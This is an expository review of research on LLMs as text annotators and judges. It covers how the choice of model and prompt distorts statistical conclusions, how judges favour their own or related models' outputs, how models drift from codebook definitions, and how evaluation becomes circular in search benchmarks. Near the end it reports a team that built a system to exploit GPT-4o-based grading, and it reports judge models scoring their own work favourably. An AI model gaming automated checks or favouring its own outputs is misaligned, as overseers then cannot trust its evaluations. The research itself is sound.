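Baumann and colleagues measured how often labelling errors lead to wrong conclusions in practice. They collected 37 labelling tasks from 21 social science datasets, on subjects such as ideology, hate speech, humour and politeness. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and 16 open-weight models with 1 to 72 billion parameters labelled about 145,000 texts. With five to seven prompts per task, some of them paraphrases of others, this produced 13 million labels.

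The researchers used these labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. Each hypothesis was that a label is more common in one group of texts than in another, for example that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. A comparison of human and model text has the same form. For each hypothesis, they ran one regression on the human labels and one for each usable combination of model and prompt. They treated the conclusion from the human labels as correct and distinguished four errors:

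- **Type I:** the model's labels show a significant difference (p < 0.05), but the human labels do not.
- **Type II:** the human labels show a significant difference, but the model's labels do not.
- **Type S (sign):** both show a significant difference, in opposite directions.
- **Type M (magnitude):** both show a significant difference in the same direction, but of a different size.

| Annotator | Overall risk | Type I | Type II | Type S | Type M |
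|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 31.2% | 26.3% | 31.7% | 4.3% | 40.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 31.6% | 25.7% | 32.4% | 5.0% | 41.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.1% | 28.7% | 32.1% | 5.3% | 49.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 50.3% | 25.8% | 59.1% | 15.7% | 77.1% |
| Random labels | 52.6% | 8.0% | 93.0% | 4.3% | – |

GPT-4o had the lowest overall risk of the 18 models. Baumann and colleagues describe the result as wrong conclusions in about 31% of hypotheses for the best models, but the overall risk is actually half the sum of the Type I, Type II and Type S error rates. The Type I rate covers only hypotheses without a difference in the human labels, and the other two cover only those with one, so both groups of hypotheses get equal weight. GPT-4o's risk would be 36% in a field where every tested difference was real and 26% in a field where none was.

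The Type M column shows how far, on average, the estimated size of a correctly detected difference was from its size in the human labels. For GPT-4o, only 2.7% of these estimates came within 10% of the human figure. This error matters even when the direction is right, because a linguist who reports that a generator uses twice as many modal verbs as people is relying on the size of the difference.

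The many Type II errors are expected if labelling errors shrink real differences, but shrinking cannot explain the Type I rate. If two groups do not differ and the annotator makes the same errors on both, only about 5% of tests should be significant by chance. GPT-4o's rate of 26% suggests that its errors often differed between the groups. The researchers also simulated annotators that made random errors, and several models did worse on some tasks than a simulated annotator with the same F1.

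The risk varied greatly by task. For GPT-4o it was 2% for recognising humour and 52% for classifying locations in children's essays about their future lives. For politeness, probably the task closest to a linguistic feature, it was 18% on Wikipedia comments and 32% on posts from Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site. A high F1 did not reliably mean a low risk. Baumann and colleagues found cases with an F1 of 0.96 and a risk of 16%, and others with an F1 of 0.93 and a risk of 50%.

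They also ran the Alternative Annotator Test on five tasks. On most of them, models that matched individual people more closely tended to have a lower risk of leading to wrong conclusions, but some models that passed the test still did.

### How easily someone can produce a chosen result

A researcher who tries several models and prompts can keep the combination that gives the preferred answer. Baumann and colleagues use the term "LLM hacking" for any wrong conclusion caused by the choice of model or prompt, whether deliberate or not. To measure the opportunity for deliberate manipulation, they counted the hypotheses for which at least one combination gave a particular wrong result. The last column covers only the hypotheses for which two prompts for the same model gave that result.

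| Wrong result | Any of 18 models | Any of the 7 best models | One of the 7 best, with two prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A difference where there is none | 94.4% | 69.7% | 59.0% |
| A real difference disappears | 98.1% | 68.1% | 61.4% |
| A real difference is reversed | 68.1% | 19.9% | 13.3% |

The seven best models include GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Using only the best models makes it much harder to reverse a difference, but a researcher can still create or hide one for about two-thirds of the hypotheses. At least one combination also gave the correct conclusion for over 96% of the hypotheses, so readers cannot tell from a published result based on a single prompt whether the researcher was careful, lucky or selective.

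### Why prompts seem to matter so little on average

Baumann and colleagues also looked for predictors of wrong conclusions. Their regression explained 15.4% of the variance, and they divided that explained part among the predictors:

| Predictor | Share of the explained variance |
|---|---|
| Whether the analysis found a significant difference | 56.6% |
| Task | 20.8% |
| Distance from the significance threshold | 10.2% |
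| F1 | 7.7% |
| Model | 2.5% |
| Interactions of F1 with task and model | 2.0% |
| Whether the prompt contained examples | 0.1% |
| Whether the prompt was detailed or short | 0.01% |

Prompt choices therefore account for far less than 1% of the explained variance, which seems to contradict how easy it is to produce a chosen result. The share is small partly because the regression recorded only two properties of a prompt. Two paraphrases of the same length without examples had the same recorded values, even if they led to opposite conclusions.

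Recording the exact wording of the prompt might not have helped, because wording can change many individual conclusions without changing the overall error rate. Suppose that two prompts each lead to the wrong conclusion on 30 of 100 hypotheses, and that their errors are independent. The choice of prompt then explains none of the variance in whether a conclusion is wrong, yet the two prompts lead to different conclusions on 42 of the 100 hypotheses.

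The regression also included F1, which depends on the prompt. The best and worst prompts for the same model differed by more than ten F1 points on average. Any harm a bad prompt did by lowering F1 was therefore counted as an effect of F1, not of the prompt.

Choosing a model and prompt after seeing the results makes a false positive more likely. If five combinations of model and prompt each had an independent 26% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one would be 78%. In reality, models and prompts share many errors, so the seven best models, with at least five prompts each, produced a false difference for about 70% of the hypotheses rather than nearly all of them.

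### Objections and later evidence

Dallas Card replied to the study in a blog post, *Language Model Hacking*. Card accepts that the choice of model and prompt can change results a great deal, but doubts that the error rates can be taken at face value.

One objection is that some of these errors may only reflect the significance threshold. If the human labels give p = 0.04 and the model's labels give p = 0.06, the study counts an error, even though the two estimates may be almost the same. Error rates did peak near the threshold, where the Type I risk was close to 70%. Card attributes this to the fragility of any fixed threshold, not to language models. Baumann and colleagues had anticipated the problem and tested whether the two estimates differed significantly from each other. The estimates did differ significantly in 61% of the cases where GPT-4o's conclusion was wrong, but also in 28%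 of the cases where it was correct. Borderline cases may therefore explain a good part of the 31% error rate, but probably not most of it.

Card also questions the hypotheses. Only 48% of them used information from the original datasets, such as an author's sex or party. The researchers generated the rest automatically by splitting the texts by length, by keyword or at random. A keyword can influence the annotator directly, so splitting by keyword may cause differential error. Card would have liked to see separate results for the random splits, where the groups cannot differ systematically. Those results would show how many false positives arise from chance alone.

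Another objection is that the human labels may be wrong. Baumann and colleagues tried to reduce this risk by removing texts on which the annotators disagreed, but this makes the data unlike a real corpus. Language models also give conflicting labels to the disputed texts, and Nakamura and colleagues found that most models were more sensitive to small prompt changes when labelling them. Removing these texts may therefore have made the labels look more stable than they would be in an ordinary corpus, where some sentences have no single correct label.

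The filtering also weakens the study's finding that the risk does not depend on how closely human annotators agree. Many of the tasks had an alpha of exactly 1 because every disputed text had been removed, so alpha is a poor measure of how difficult those tasks were for people.

In 2026, Yang and Wang had eight open-weight models relabel the data from two published studies, and the results support the general conclusion, though on fewer cases. The first study was a trial of a reading programme. Human scores of pupils' essays showed an effect of 0.44, while the models' scores showed effects between 0.19 and 0.35. The model whose scores correlated best with the human scores did not give the effect closest to 0.44. The second study examined whether Russian state television linked Russian officials to good economic news more often than to bad. Crowd workers' labels indicated that it did, but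 labels from two of the eight models indicated the opposite. The crowd workers may also have made mistakes, but at least one of these conclusions must be wrong.

Timoneda and Vallejo Vera report a similar reversal in a dataset where 48% of the rows were mislabelled and the errors were concentrated on the variable for political party. In another task, the models made similar errors and the choice of model hardly affected the result, but the generative models still overestimated the effect. Repeating the analysis with a second model would not have exposed that bias.

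None of this research measures how often labelling errors distort a comparison of human and model text. Baumann and colleagues compared parties, authors and topics, and their tasks did not include parts of speech or verb frames. The newest models they tested date from 2025. Nakamura and colleagues tested newer models, including GPT-5.5, but did not measure how often disagreements between the models and people change a conclusion.

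For some grammatical features, the risk may be much lower. Labelling errors cannot change the gap between two corpora by more than the sum of the annotator's error rates on them. GPT-5 was 99% accurate for the verb *consider* in human text. If an annotator were that accurate on both corpora, the observed gap would be within 2 percentage points of the true one. An observed gap of 10 points would then mean a true gap of at least 8 points, but labelling errors could account for all of a 1-point gap.

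## Whether the annotator's own preferences enter the labels

Error rates could differ between human and model text because the annotator model wrote some of the texts itself. Suppose GPT-4o marks polite sentences in two corpora, one written by people and one it generated. It might show self-preference, rating its own text too favourably and accepting some of its own neutral sentences as polite. Familiarity, a separate effect, might make its labels more accurate on its own text, because the wording is of a kind it would produce. Substitution occurs when GPT-4o applies its own idea of politeness instead of the codebook's, for example by marking every sentence that contains *please* as polite, even a sarcastic one.

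These effects would leave different errors in the labels:

| Effect | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preference, favourable label (*polite*) | Higher on its own text | Lower on its own text |
| Self-preference, unfavourable label (*ungrammatical*) | Lower on its own text | Higher on its own text |
| Familiarity | Higher on its own text | Higher on its own text |
| Substitution, the model's category is too broad | Little changed | Lower on all text |
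| Substitution, the model's category is too narrow | Lower on all text | Little changed |

Familiarity can distort a comparison by making the labels more accurate for one corpus than for the other. Suppose 5% of the sentences in both corpora contain a feature. If GPT-4o had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% on human text, but 97% and 98% on its own text, it would report the feature in 9.25% of the human sentences and 6.75% of its own. GPT-4o would then seem to underuse the feature. Substitution affects both corpora, but it distorts the comparison when borderline cases, such as sarcastic uses of *please*, are more common in one of them.

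Most research covers only self-preference, and measures it in ratings of quality instead of labels.

### How much self-preference is deserved

Much of this research builds on *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), which studied summaries. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng fine-tuned models on a few examples to recognise their own text, and found that the better a model recognised its summaries, the more it favoured them. They called this initial evidence that recognition causes the preference. But there is no correct summary to check against, so a model that chooses its own may have written the better one.

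In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used mathematics, factual knowledge and programming questions that have correct answers, and had eleven open-weight models act as judges. Each judge compared its own answers with those of seven other models, including GPT-4o, and saw every pair in both orders.

The stronger judges were usually right when they chose their own answers. On mathematics problems that only one of the two models had solved, Qwen2.5-72B was right 97% of the times it chose its own answer. But when its own answer was wrong, it still chose it 86% of the time. Both figures can hold because the model seldom got these problems wrong.

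The 86% may not reflect bias, because a model that cannot solve a problem may also be unable to recognise the solution, whoever wrote the wrong answer beside it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this explanation by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge is just as likely to choose the replacement, authorship does not explain its error. In reproductions of four earlier studies, with 37,448 comparisons in all, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded this control.

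That average conceals large differences between models and tasks:

| Judge and task | Probability of choosing its own inferior answer | Difference from another model's inferior answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, factual questions | 65.4% | +23.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B, factual questions | 62.0% | +19.3 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, factual questions | 35.5% | +0.3 points |
| GPT-4, CNN news summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 points |
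| GPT-4, XSUM news summaries | 47.2% | −22.8 points |

Some of the strongest models still favoured their own wrong answers by about 20 points. GPT-4 did the opposite on news summaries, the task that Panickssery and colleagues used. That result is less reliable than the others because GPT-5, another OpenAI model, judged which summary was worse.

The control may be weak if the replacement's answer is more obviously wrong than the judge's. Roytburg and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only replacements that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. The results were consistent with the main ones, though less precise.

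Differences in quality also distort comparisons between model families. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), judges from four open-weight families made 9,312 pairwise judgements. No judge saw its own text, but each saw text from another model in its family. At first, Qwen appeared to favour its own family by 16 points and Yi not at all, because Qwen's answers were the best of the four and Yi's the worst.

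Awuni and colleagues then held the text constant and compared the judges. Judges supported answers from their own model family 6.7 points more than the other three judges did, and the difference was positive for every family (3.4 to 8.4 points). Adding blind human verdicts on 248 of the pairs to the analysis did not reduce the effect. The judges also reversed 55% of their verdicts when the two answers changed places, which cannot happen when a model labels one sentence at a time.

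Newer models do not all favour text from their own family. For *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026), Popov had three models write 90 texts and then score all of them for writing quality from 0 to 10. Popov compared each model's score for its own family's texts with the score expected from the model's general severity and the quality of the texts. GPT-6.1 Sol scored its family's texts 0.34 points above the expected score and Gemini 4 Argon 0.55 above, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored its family's texts 0.28 below. The estimate of quality comes from the same three models, so the method cannot distinguish self-preference from a defensible difference in taste. Even so, a researcher cannot assume that an annotator model's errors will favour its own text.

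### When the prompt reveals who wrote the text

In all of these comparisons, the judges did not know who had written the text. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of knowing the source from the effect of the text. Ten models, including GPT-5.5, each chose sets of 20 story elements from 200 ready-made sentences. The models wrote nothing themselves, so a judge could not react to their style. The same ten models then scored the sets from 1 to 7 for qualities such as originality and coherence.

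When the sets had no source labels, Kimi K2.6 scored its own sets 1.09 points higher than other models' sets, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's sets highly. After the researchers adjusted for set quality and judge severity, and excluded two judges that barely distinguished between sets, the average self-preference was 0.003 points.

They next described some sets to the judge as "your own selection" and others as the work of "another language model", sometimes falsely. Sets described as the judge's own averaged about 4.9, and those described as another model's averaged about 4.5. The actual source made almost no difference. All ten judges gave higher scores to sets described as their own.

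File names can have a similar effect. Popov gave the three judges identical documents under names such as *Document_from_Sergey* and *Document_from_ChatGPT*, which were included in the prompt. In the study with 90 generated texts, all three judges scored a text 0.11 to 0.13 points lower on average when the name indicated a language model rather than a person. Scores for some texts shifted more than this, in both directions. In an earlier test with four human-written documents, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored one document 0.75 points higher under its own name than under its rivals' names, and another 0.56 points lower.

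A linguist could introduce this bias by accident if a script sends an identifier such as *human_017* or *gpt4o_017* with each sentence, because the identifier reveals the source to the annotator model. Neutral identifiers prevent this with no extra work. Warning the model about its bias is a poor alternative. Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Mirror*, added such a warning to the prompt of a small Llama model that compared news summaries, and the warning corrected none of the biased choices.

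### Preference leakage between related models

Neutral identifiers do not remove the style of the text, and a generator can learn another model's style through training. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether judges favour models trained on text from the judge or a related model. They gave the same 30,000 prompts to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, and trained separate copies of a smaller student model on each set of replies. The three large models then judged the students' answers in pairs.

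The preference leakage score measures how much better each student does with its related judge. For one student, the calculation is:

excess = (win rate with the related judge − average win rate with both judges) ÷ average win rate with both judges

The score for a pair is the mean of the two students' excesses. Suppose GPT-4o's student wins 60% of its comparisons with Gemini's student when GPT-4o is the judge, and 40% when Gemini is. Its average win rate is 50%, so its excess is (60 − 50) ÷ 50, or 20%. If there are no ties, Gemini's student wins 60% with Gemini as the judge and 40% with GPT-4o. Its excess is also 20%, so the score for the pair is 20%.

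Li and colleagues varied the relationship between the judge and the model that wrote the training text. The scores below are averages over two collections of questions:

| Who wrote the student's training text | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge itself | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's text, answering the same prompts | 19.3% |
| A model trained on the judge's text, answering different prompts | 22.3% |
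| A model from the judge's series (GPT-4o, with GPT-4 Turbo as judge) | 8.9% |
| A model from an older or newer series (GPT-4o, with GPT-3.5 Turbo as judge) | 2.8% |

The decline fits the idea that more closely related models share more preferences, but it could also arise because GPT-3.5 Turbo is a weaker judge than GPT-4o. A judge that chose at random would produce a score of zero whatever its family. The whole table also depends on one pair of students, both versions of Mistral-7B, one trained on text from GPT-4o and the other on text from Gemini. When Li and colleagues paired GPT-4o with Llama 3.3 instead, the score was −0.1% for the Mistral students and 1.7% for students based on Qwen, even though each judge had written its student's training text.

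The judges did not need to recognise their students' text to favour it. GPT-4o identified its student's text with 41% accuracy in one test and 52% in another, which is no better than guessing. The texts did differ, because a small classifier trained to tell the three students apart did so with 82% accuracy. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, the score for the GPT and Gemini pair fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing the formatting lowered it to 9.8%.

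Developers often train models on other models' output, so a study that compares human text with text from a generator other than GPT-4o may still be using a model trained on GPT-4o's output. Researchers may have no way to find out, because developers seldom publish their training data.

### When the model replaces the codebook's category

Substitution can happen even if no language model wrote any of the texts. Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, point out that a label such as *protest* can have several written definitions. The annotator model has to follow the codebook's definition, or it will measure a different concept under the same name. The dialect errors described earlier may be an example of substitution, if GPT-4o-mini treated any non-standard grammar as a sign of multiple negation.

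In an extreme version of the problem, the category does not exist. Dunn and Eida (2025), in *LLMs Learn Constructions That Humans Do Not Know*, collected 100 sentences for each of five ordinary constructions, including the passive and the double object (*I give his case some thought*). They also made up names for constructions, such as "Reverted Focus". Each prompt gave GPT-4 one of these names, an example sentence and six more sentences, and asked for the three that belonged with the example. All the sentences in a prompt came from the same ordinary construction, so there was no grammatical difference to find.

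GPT-4 almost always returned three sentences anyway, and it reported no match in only a few cases. Its groupings were 90% to 95% consistent across different examples, and the invented names made little difference. For instance, it repeatedly separated *All tropical cyclones are driven by high heat content waters* from *Pressure for change is driven by the wish of women*, though both are plain passives. Dunn and Eida conclude that GPT-4 has learned constructions that people do not recognise, and that a linguist who had proposed one of them would have found strong but false support for it.

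The consistency figure may be weak evidence about hidden constructions. Each combination of a construction and an invented name had 100 prompts with six sentences each. That produces 1,500 pairings, while 100 sentences can form 4,950 different pairs. Most of the pairs that appeared together in a prompt would have done so only once, and a pair that appears once cannot be sorted inconsistently. If the figure includes those pairs, sorting at random would also score above 90%.

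Dunn and Eida examined language models' internal numerical representations of the sentences and found further divisions within single constructions. This supports their conclusion, but the models could also have separated the sentences by topic or vocabulary. The firmer result is that GPT-4 produces labelled examples even for a meaningless category, so such examples are no evidence that a category is real.

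Real categories allow a more direct test, in which researchers swap the definitions. If the codebook now defines *march* with the text that used to define *rally*, a model that follows the codebook should label rallies as marches. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, did this for three sets of political texts, using ten different rearrangements and 1,000 documents from each set. These are the results for Mistral-7B:

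| Texts | Followed the new definition | Kept the original label | Gave another label or an invalid answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| US protest events, 8 categories | 10.8% | 55.8% | 33.5% |
| Political violence in Pakistan, 12 categories | 12.9% | 20.9% | 66.2% |
| Party manifestos, 49 categories | 3.2% | 30.3% | 66.5% |

Fine-tuning made the models more accurate on the ordinary task but hardly better at following swapped definitions. In all six combinations of model and dataset, it increased the share of answers that kept the original labels after the swap, by 5 to 29 percentage points. It reliably increased the share that followed the new definitions in only one combination, by 2 points. A model can therefore score high accuracy without using the codebook's definitions, as long as they match the usual meanings of the labels.

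GPT-4 also kept in part to the labels' usual meanings when given swapped definitions. In *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?*, Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues (2025) scored it against the original labels on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, swapping the definitions lowered its score only from 0.83 to 0.74. If GPT-4 had fully followed the swapped definitions, the score would have been around zero or below. The definitions mattered more for specialised categories, such as types of well-being in posts about mental health, where the score fell from 0.35 to 0.17.

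Mohammadi and colleagues read the falls as evidence that models rely heavily on the definitions they receive, but the fall on the first task was small, which suggests the opposite. GPT-4 also declined to answer on that task when the definitions were plainly wrong, so it could at least detect the conflict.

Swapped definitions are a harsh test, because a model might reasonably treat them as a mistake. Mishra and colleagues note that they did not test the more common case, in which a codebook keeps a label's usual meaning but changes which borderline cases it covers. They also did not test GPT-4o, which may follow instructions better than the small and medium-sized open-weight models they used.

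Worked examples can help. The models followed the new definitions much more often when the examples were labelled according to them. Examples that contradict the written rules can mislead a model for the same reason, so the most useful examples show where the codebook departs from a term's everyday meaning. A validation sample can reveal substitution even if it contains only human text, provided the human annotators followed the codebook.

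### From quality ratings to linguistic labels

Studies of self-preference mostly measure judgments of which of two texts is better, or how good one text is. Deciding whether a verb is passive leaves much less room for taste. Some cases are doubtful, since *the door was closed* can describe an event or a state, but neither answer flatters the writer. Calling a sentence polite or fluent is partly a compliment, so these labels leave more room for taste. It is reasonable to expect little self-preference in labels like "passive" and more in labels like "polite" or "fluent".

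*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) is the closest test of this expectation. Twelve models judged their own and each other's outputs by answering yes-or-no questions. Some questions asked whether a reply followed a written instruction, such as avoiding commas, and others asked whether a computer program would pass a given test. The researchers could check every answer automatically, so they knew when a judge was wrong.

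They measured how often the judge wrongly accepted texts that failed the criterion, then divided its rate for its own texts by its rate for texts from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. At a ratio of 1.3, a judge that wrongly accepts 10% of other models' failures would accept 13% of its own, so its specificity would be 90% on their texts and 87% on its own.

| Judge | Written instructions (95% interval) | Computer programs (95% interval) |
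|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 (0.48–2.53) | 20.15 (16.57–24.58) |
| Qwen3 235B | 1.30 (1.11–1.48) | 0.83 (0.62–1.07) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 (1.02–1.14) | 1.03 (0.97–1.08) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 (0.64–1.32) | 1.78 (1.58–1.99) |

On written instructions, 11 of the 12 ratios were above 1, but most were close to 1, and only those of Qwen3 235B and Gemma 3 27B were statistically significant. This is mildly reassuring, because these questions resemble labelling a formal feature.

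GPT-5's ratio of 20 for programs shows that the problem can occur even when a question has a definite answer. GPT-5 judged 97% of the tests correctly overall, but its errors were heavily concentrated on its own programs. To check whether those programs were simply harder to judge, Pombal and colleagues grouped the texts by how often all twelve judges were right about them. GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15 in the three harder groups, but 0 in the easiest.

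This check does not rule out a misunderstanding peculiar to GPT-5. A model that misreads a problem when it writes a program may misread it in the same way when it checks the program. Similarly, a model asked for a request could write a suggestion and then label it as a request. Substitution would then look like self-preference, because the same mistaken category shaped both the text and the label.

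When the judges assessed medical conversations, self-preference was stronger for criteria about communication than for criteria about accuracy, which supports the idea that taste affects their verdicts. GPT-5 scored its own replies four to five points too high on a 100-point scale, after adjustment for its general leniency. The conversations had no answer key, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority vote of five other models as the reference.

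There is less evidence about familiarity. If models labelled their own text more accurately, they should wrongly accept fewer of their own failures, but most of the ratios on written instructions suggest that they accept slightly more. The ratios don't measure sensitivity, however, so a judge might still recognise more of its own successes.

Awuni and colleagues found that a judge model assigned about twice the probability to each word or part of a word when the text came from its own model family. Adjusting for this predictability reduced the judges' preference for their own family's text by 61%. They do not claim this proves that predictability causes the preference, but it suggests that judges rate familiar text higher. That would not mean they label it more accurately.

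*DarkBench* (2025), a test for manipulative patterns in the replies of language models, used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro as annotators. It compared the average score each annotator gave models from its own family with the average it gave other models, and checked whether the other annotators showed the same difference. This design suits a real labelling task, but a difference between annotators does not show which of them is wrong.

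A search for direct tests of self-preference found only the study by Pombal and colleagues, which used yes-or-no questions with known answers to compare a model's error rates on its own text and on other models' text. The study did not include GPT-4o or human-written text, and the search found no such test for linguistic labels. The size of GPT-4o's self-preference when it labels passives, requests or polite sentences is therefore unknown, and it cannot be inferred from the ratings studies.

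To measure whether GPT-4o favors its own sentences, researchers would need human labels for sentences written by GPT-4o, other models and people, plus labels for the same sentences from another developer's model. If GPT-4o wrongly accepted its own sentences more often than the rest, and the second model did not show the same pattern, the difficulty of the sentences could not easily explain the difference. Most researchers can run this test only until OpenAI shuts GPT-4o down.

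## When the annotator is also a system under study

An annotator model's labels can mislead a researcher who is also studying that model, even if the model isn't biased toward its own writing. A result is circular if the same model, or a closely related one, produces both the data being studied and the labels used to measure it. The kind of error depends on how the researcher uses the labels.

Some researchers treat a model's labels as correct and score systems against them, sometimes including the model that produced the labels. In that case, high agreement partly measures the model's consistency with itself. Others use one model to label a human corpus and a generated one, then compare how often each feature appears. This comparison does not score any system against the labels, so self-agreement cannot inflate the result, but labeling errors cancel only if they are equally common in both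 corpora.

### The annotator as a ceiling

Suppose GPT-4o labels 1,000 sentences as requests or non-requests, and 90% of the labels are correct. A researcher then uses these labels as the answer key to score four systems.

| System | True accuracy | Agreement with GPT-4o's labels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, second run | 90% | about 100% |
| A system that makes no errors | 100% | 90% |
| A related model that shares half of GPT-4o's errors | 90% | 90% |
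| An unrelated model with independent errors | 95% | 86% |

The second run of GPT-4o gets nearly full marks because it repeats GPT-4o's own mistakes in the answer key. The perfect system loses a mark wherever the key is wrong. The unrelated model comes last, even though it is more accurate than GPT-4o. It scores below a less accurate model related to GPT-4o, which makes some of the same mistakes as the key.

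The search researcher Ian Soboroff, quoted in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025), objects that using an LLM's labels as the answer key amounts to "setting that LLM as a ceiling on performance". The evaluation cannot show that a system is better than the annotator, because it counts every improvement on the annotator's labels as an error.

The ceiling that an annotator's errors place on measured accuracy hardly matters while every system being tested is much less accurate than the annotator. It now matters a good deal for GPT-4o because newer models label more accurately. If a researcher scored GPT-5 against GPT-4o's labels, GPT-5 would lose marks for correctly labeling items that GPT-4o got wrong. Having people correct GPT-4o's labels first helps only to the extent that they notice the errors, and people tend to accept labels they are shown.

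### Measurements from search evaluation

Researchers who evaluate search engines have measured this effect directly. A search system answers a query with a ranked list of passages. Assessors, traditionally people, label each passage with a relevance grade, and a formula called NDCG turns the grades into a score from 0 to 1, where 1 means the most relevant passages come first.

The program UMBRELA assigns the grades automatically. It prompts GPT-4o to do this, according to *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (Meng, Mo and colleagues, 2026), so the evidence about UMBRELA is largely evidence about GPT-4o as an annotator. In 2024 the organisers of TREC, a long-running series of shared tests for search systems, used both UMBRELA and human assessors to score 75 systems. The two sets of scores ranked the systems similarly.

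Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, simulated what would happen if every system contained UMBRELA. They sorted each system's list by UMBRELA's grades, keeping the original order for ties. They then scored the new lists twice, once with UMBRELA's grades and once with human grades.

Twelve systems scored above 0.95 with UMBRELA's grades, which would leave them almost no room to improve. The same twelve scored only 0.68 to 0.72 with human grades.

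UMBRELA and the human assessors also disagreed more about which systems were better. Among the best 60 systems, they had disagreed on about 8% of all pairs before the re-sorting, and they disagreed on 18% afterwards. Clarke and Dietz report this as Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other:

τ = 1 − 2 × share of pairs in the opposite order

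| Best systems by human grades | Original lists | Lists sorted by UMBRELA |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| 10 | not reported | 0.38 |
| 5 | not reported | −0.40 |

The inflated scores are the more convincing part of this result. A list sorted by UMBRELA's grades is already in the best order under those grades, so it has to score close to 1 unless the system failed to retrieve good passages. Disagreement may also have risen because sorting every list by the same grades makes the systems more alike, and small differences are harder to rank under any method, especially as people had judged only 27 queries. For the best 20 systems, most of the disagreement was there before the simulation. The figure for the top five is based on only ten pairs, of which UMBRELA reversed seven.

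In this experiment, human assessors scored the lists re-sorted with UMBRELA higher than the originals, so it was not a bad annotator, and a developer would be right to build it into a search system. However, it was no longer useful for evaluating the systems that contained it.

The problem has occurred in a real entry as well as in simulations. A team built a system to exploit automatic grading. The system pooled passages from 15 preliminary rankings and had GPT-4o grade them, and the team submitted the result. The entry ranked fifth by UMBRELA's grades and 28th by human grades.

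### Bias towards related systems

A judge may also favour systems that don't contain it. Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, had Google's Gemini models grade passages for two older sets of TREC queries. They compared seven rankings by language models with BM25, a method based on matching keywords, and with a "perfect" ranking that sorted the retrieved passages by their human grades. These are the scores for the 2019 queries:

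| Ranking | Human grades | Gemini 1.5 Pro's grades |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Seven language-model rankings | 0.67–0.75 | 0.88–0.95 |
| Sorted by human grades | 0.89 | 0.86 |

Gemini placed all seven language-model rankings above the ranking that people considered best. Balog and colleagues call this a clear and substantial bias. Most of the seven rankings came from models outside the Gemini family.

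The comparison is somewhat unfair because it is circular in the other direction. The "perfect" ranking was sorted by the same human grades used to score it, just as the UMBRELA lists were sorted and scored by UMBRELA's grades. BM25 is a more neutral baseline, since it uses neither set of grades. The language-model rankings beat BM25 by an average of 0.21 with human grades and 0.20 with Gemini's. On the 2020 queries, the leads were 0.21 and 0.18. The bias therefore disappears when the rankings are measured against BM25, although Gemini's scores bunch near the top of the scale, which may hide some favouritism.

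Balog and colleagues also tested whether Gemini favours text written by a language model. They had Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrite the passages in 4,000 query-passage pairs, and Gemini 1.5 Pro graded both versions. If anything, the rewritten passages received slightly lower grades. So a judge can agree suspiciously well with other models about which passages to choose without preferring model-written text.

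Meng and colleagues used eight ranking models from three families as judges. Each judge gave the highest score to the system built on the same model, then to systems from the same family, then to the rest. The first result is almost inevitable because the model applies the same calculation twice, so the preference for systems from the same family is more informative. In roughly 40% to 50% of comparisons, these judges matched human assessors at least as well as UMBRELA did, so good agreement with people does not prevent a judge from favoring its own and related systems.

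### The case for automatic judgments

Upadhyay and colleagues analysed the TREC results in 2024 and concluded that UMBRELA's judgments can replace fully manual ones. Their main evidence was a Kendall's tau of 0.89 across all 75 systems. They also found that involving people in the automatic process, despite the extra cost, did not bring its results closer to those of fully manual judging.

Thomas and colleagues at Microsoft question the use of human judges as the standard. Balog and colleagues report that Microsoft's Bing has used language models to grade the relevance of search results since late 2022. Its developers chose the prompt by comparing the model's grades with feedback from the people who had made the searches. The model's grades matched that feedback substantially better than those of hired human judges. Trained assessors still check the model's grades regularly.

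This argument is serious because Clarke and Dietz treat human grades as the truth, when a hired assessor is also guessing what somebody else wanted to find. But it does not justify using a judge to evaluate a system that contains that judge. Even a judge that predicts searchers' wishes better than a hired assessor makes some errors, and the system will repeat those errors without losing any marks for them.

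The two sides disagree less about the data than their titles suggest. Clarke and Dietz reproduced the close agreement between UMBRELA and people on the original systems, few of which contained a language-model judge. Automatic grades can therefore be adequate for systems built independently of the judge but useless for those that include it. Clarke and Dietz expect independent systems to become rarer, since including a judge improves a system.

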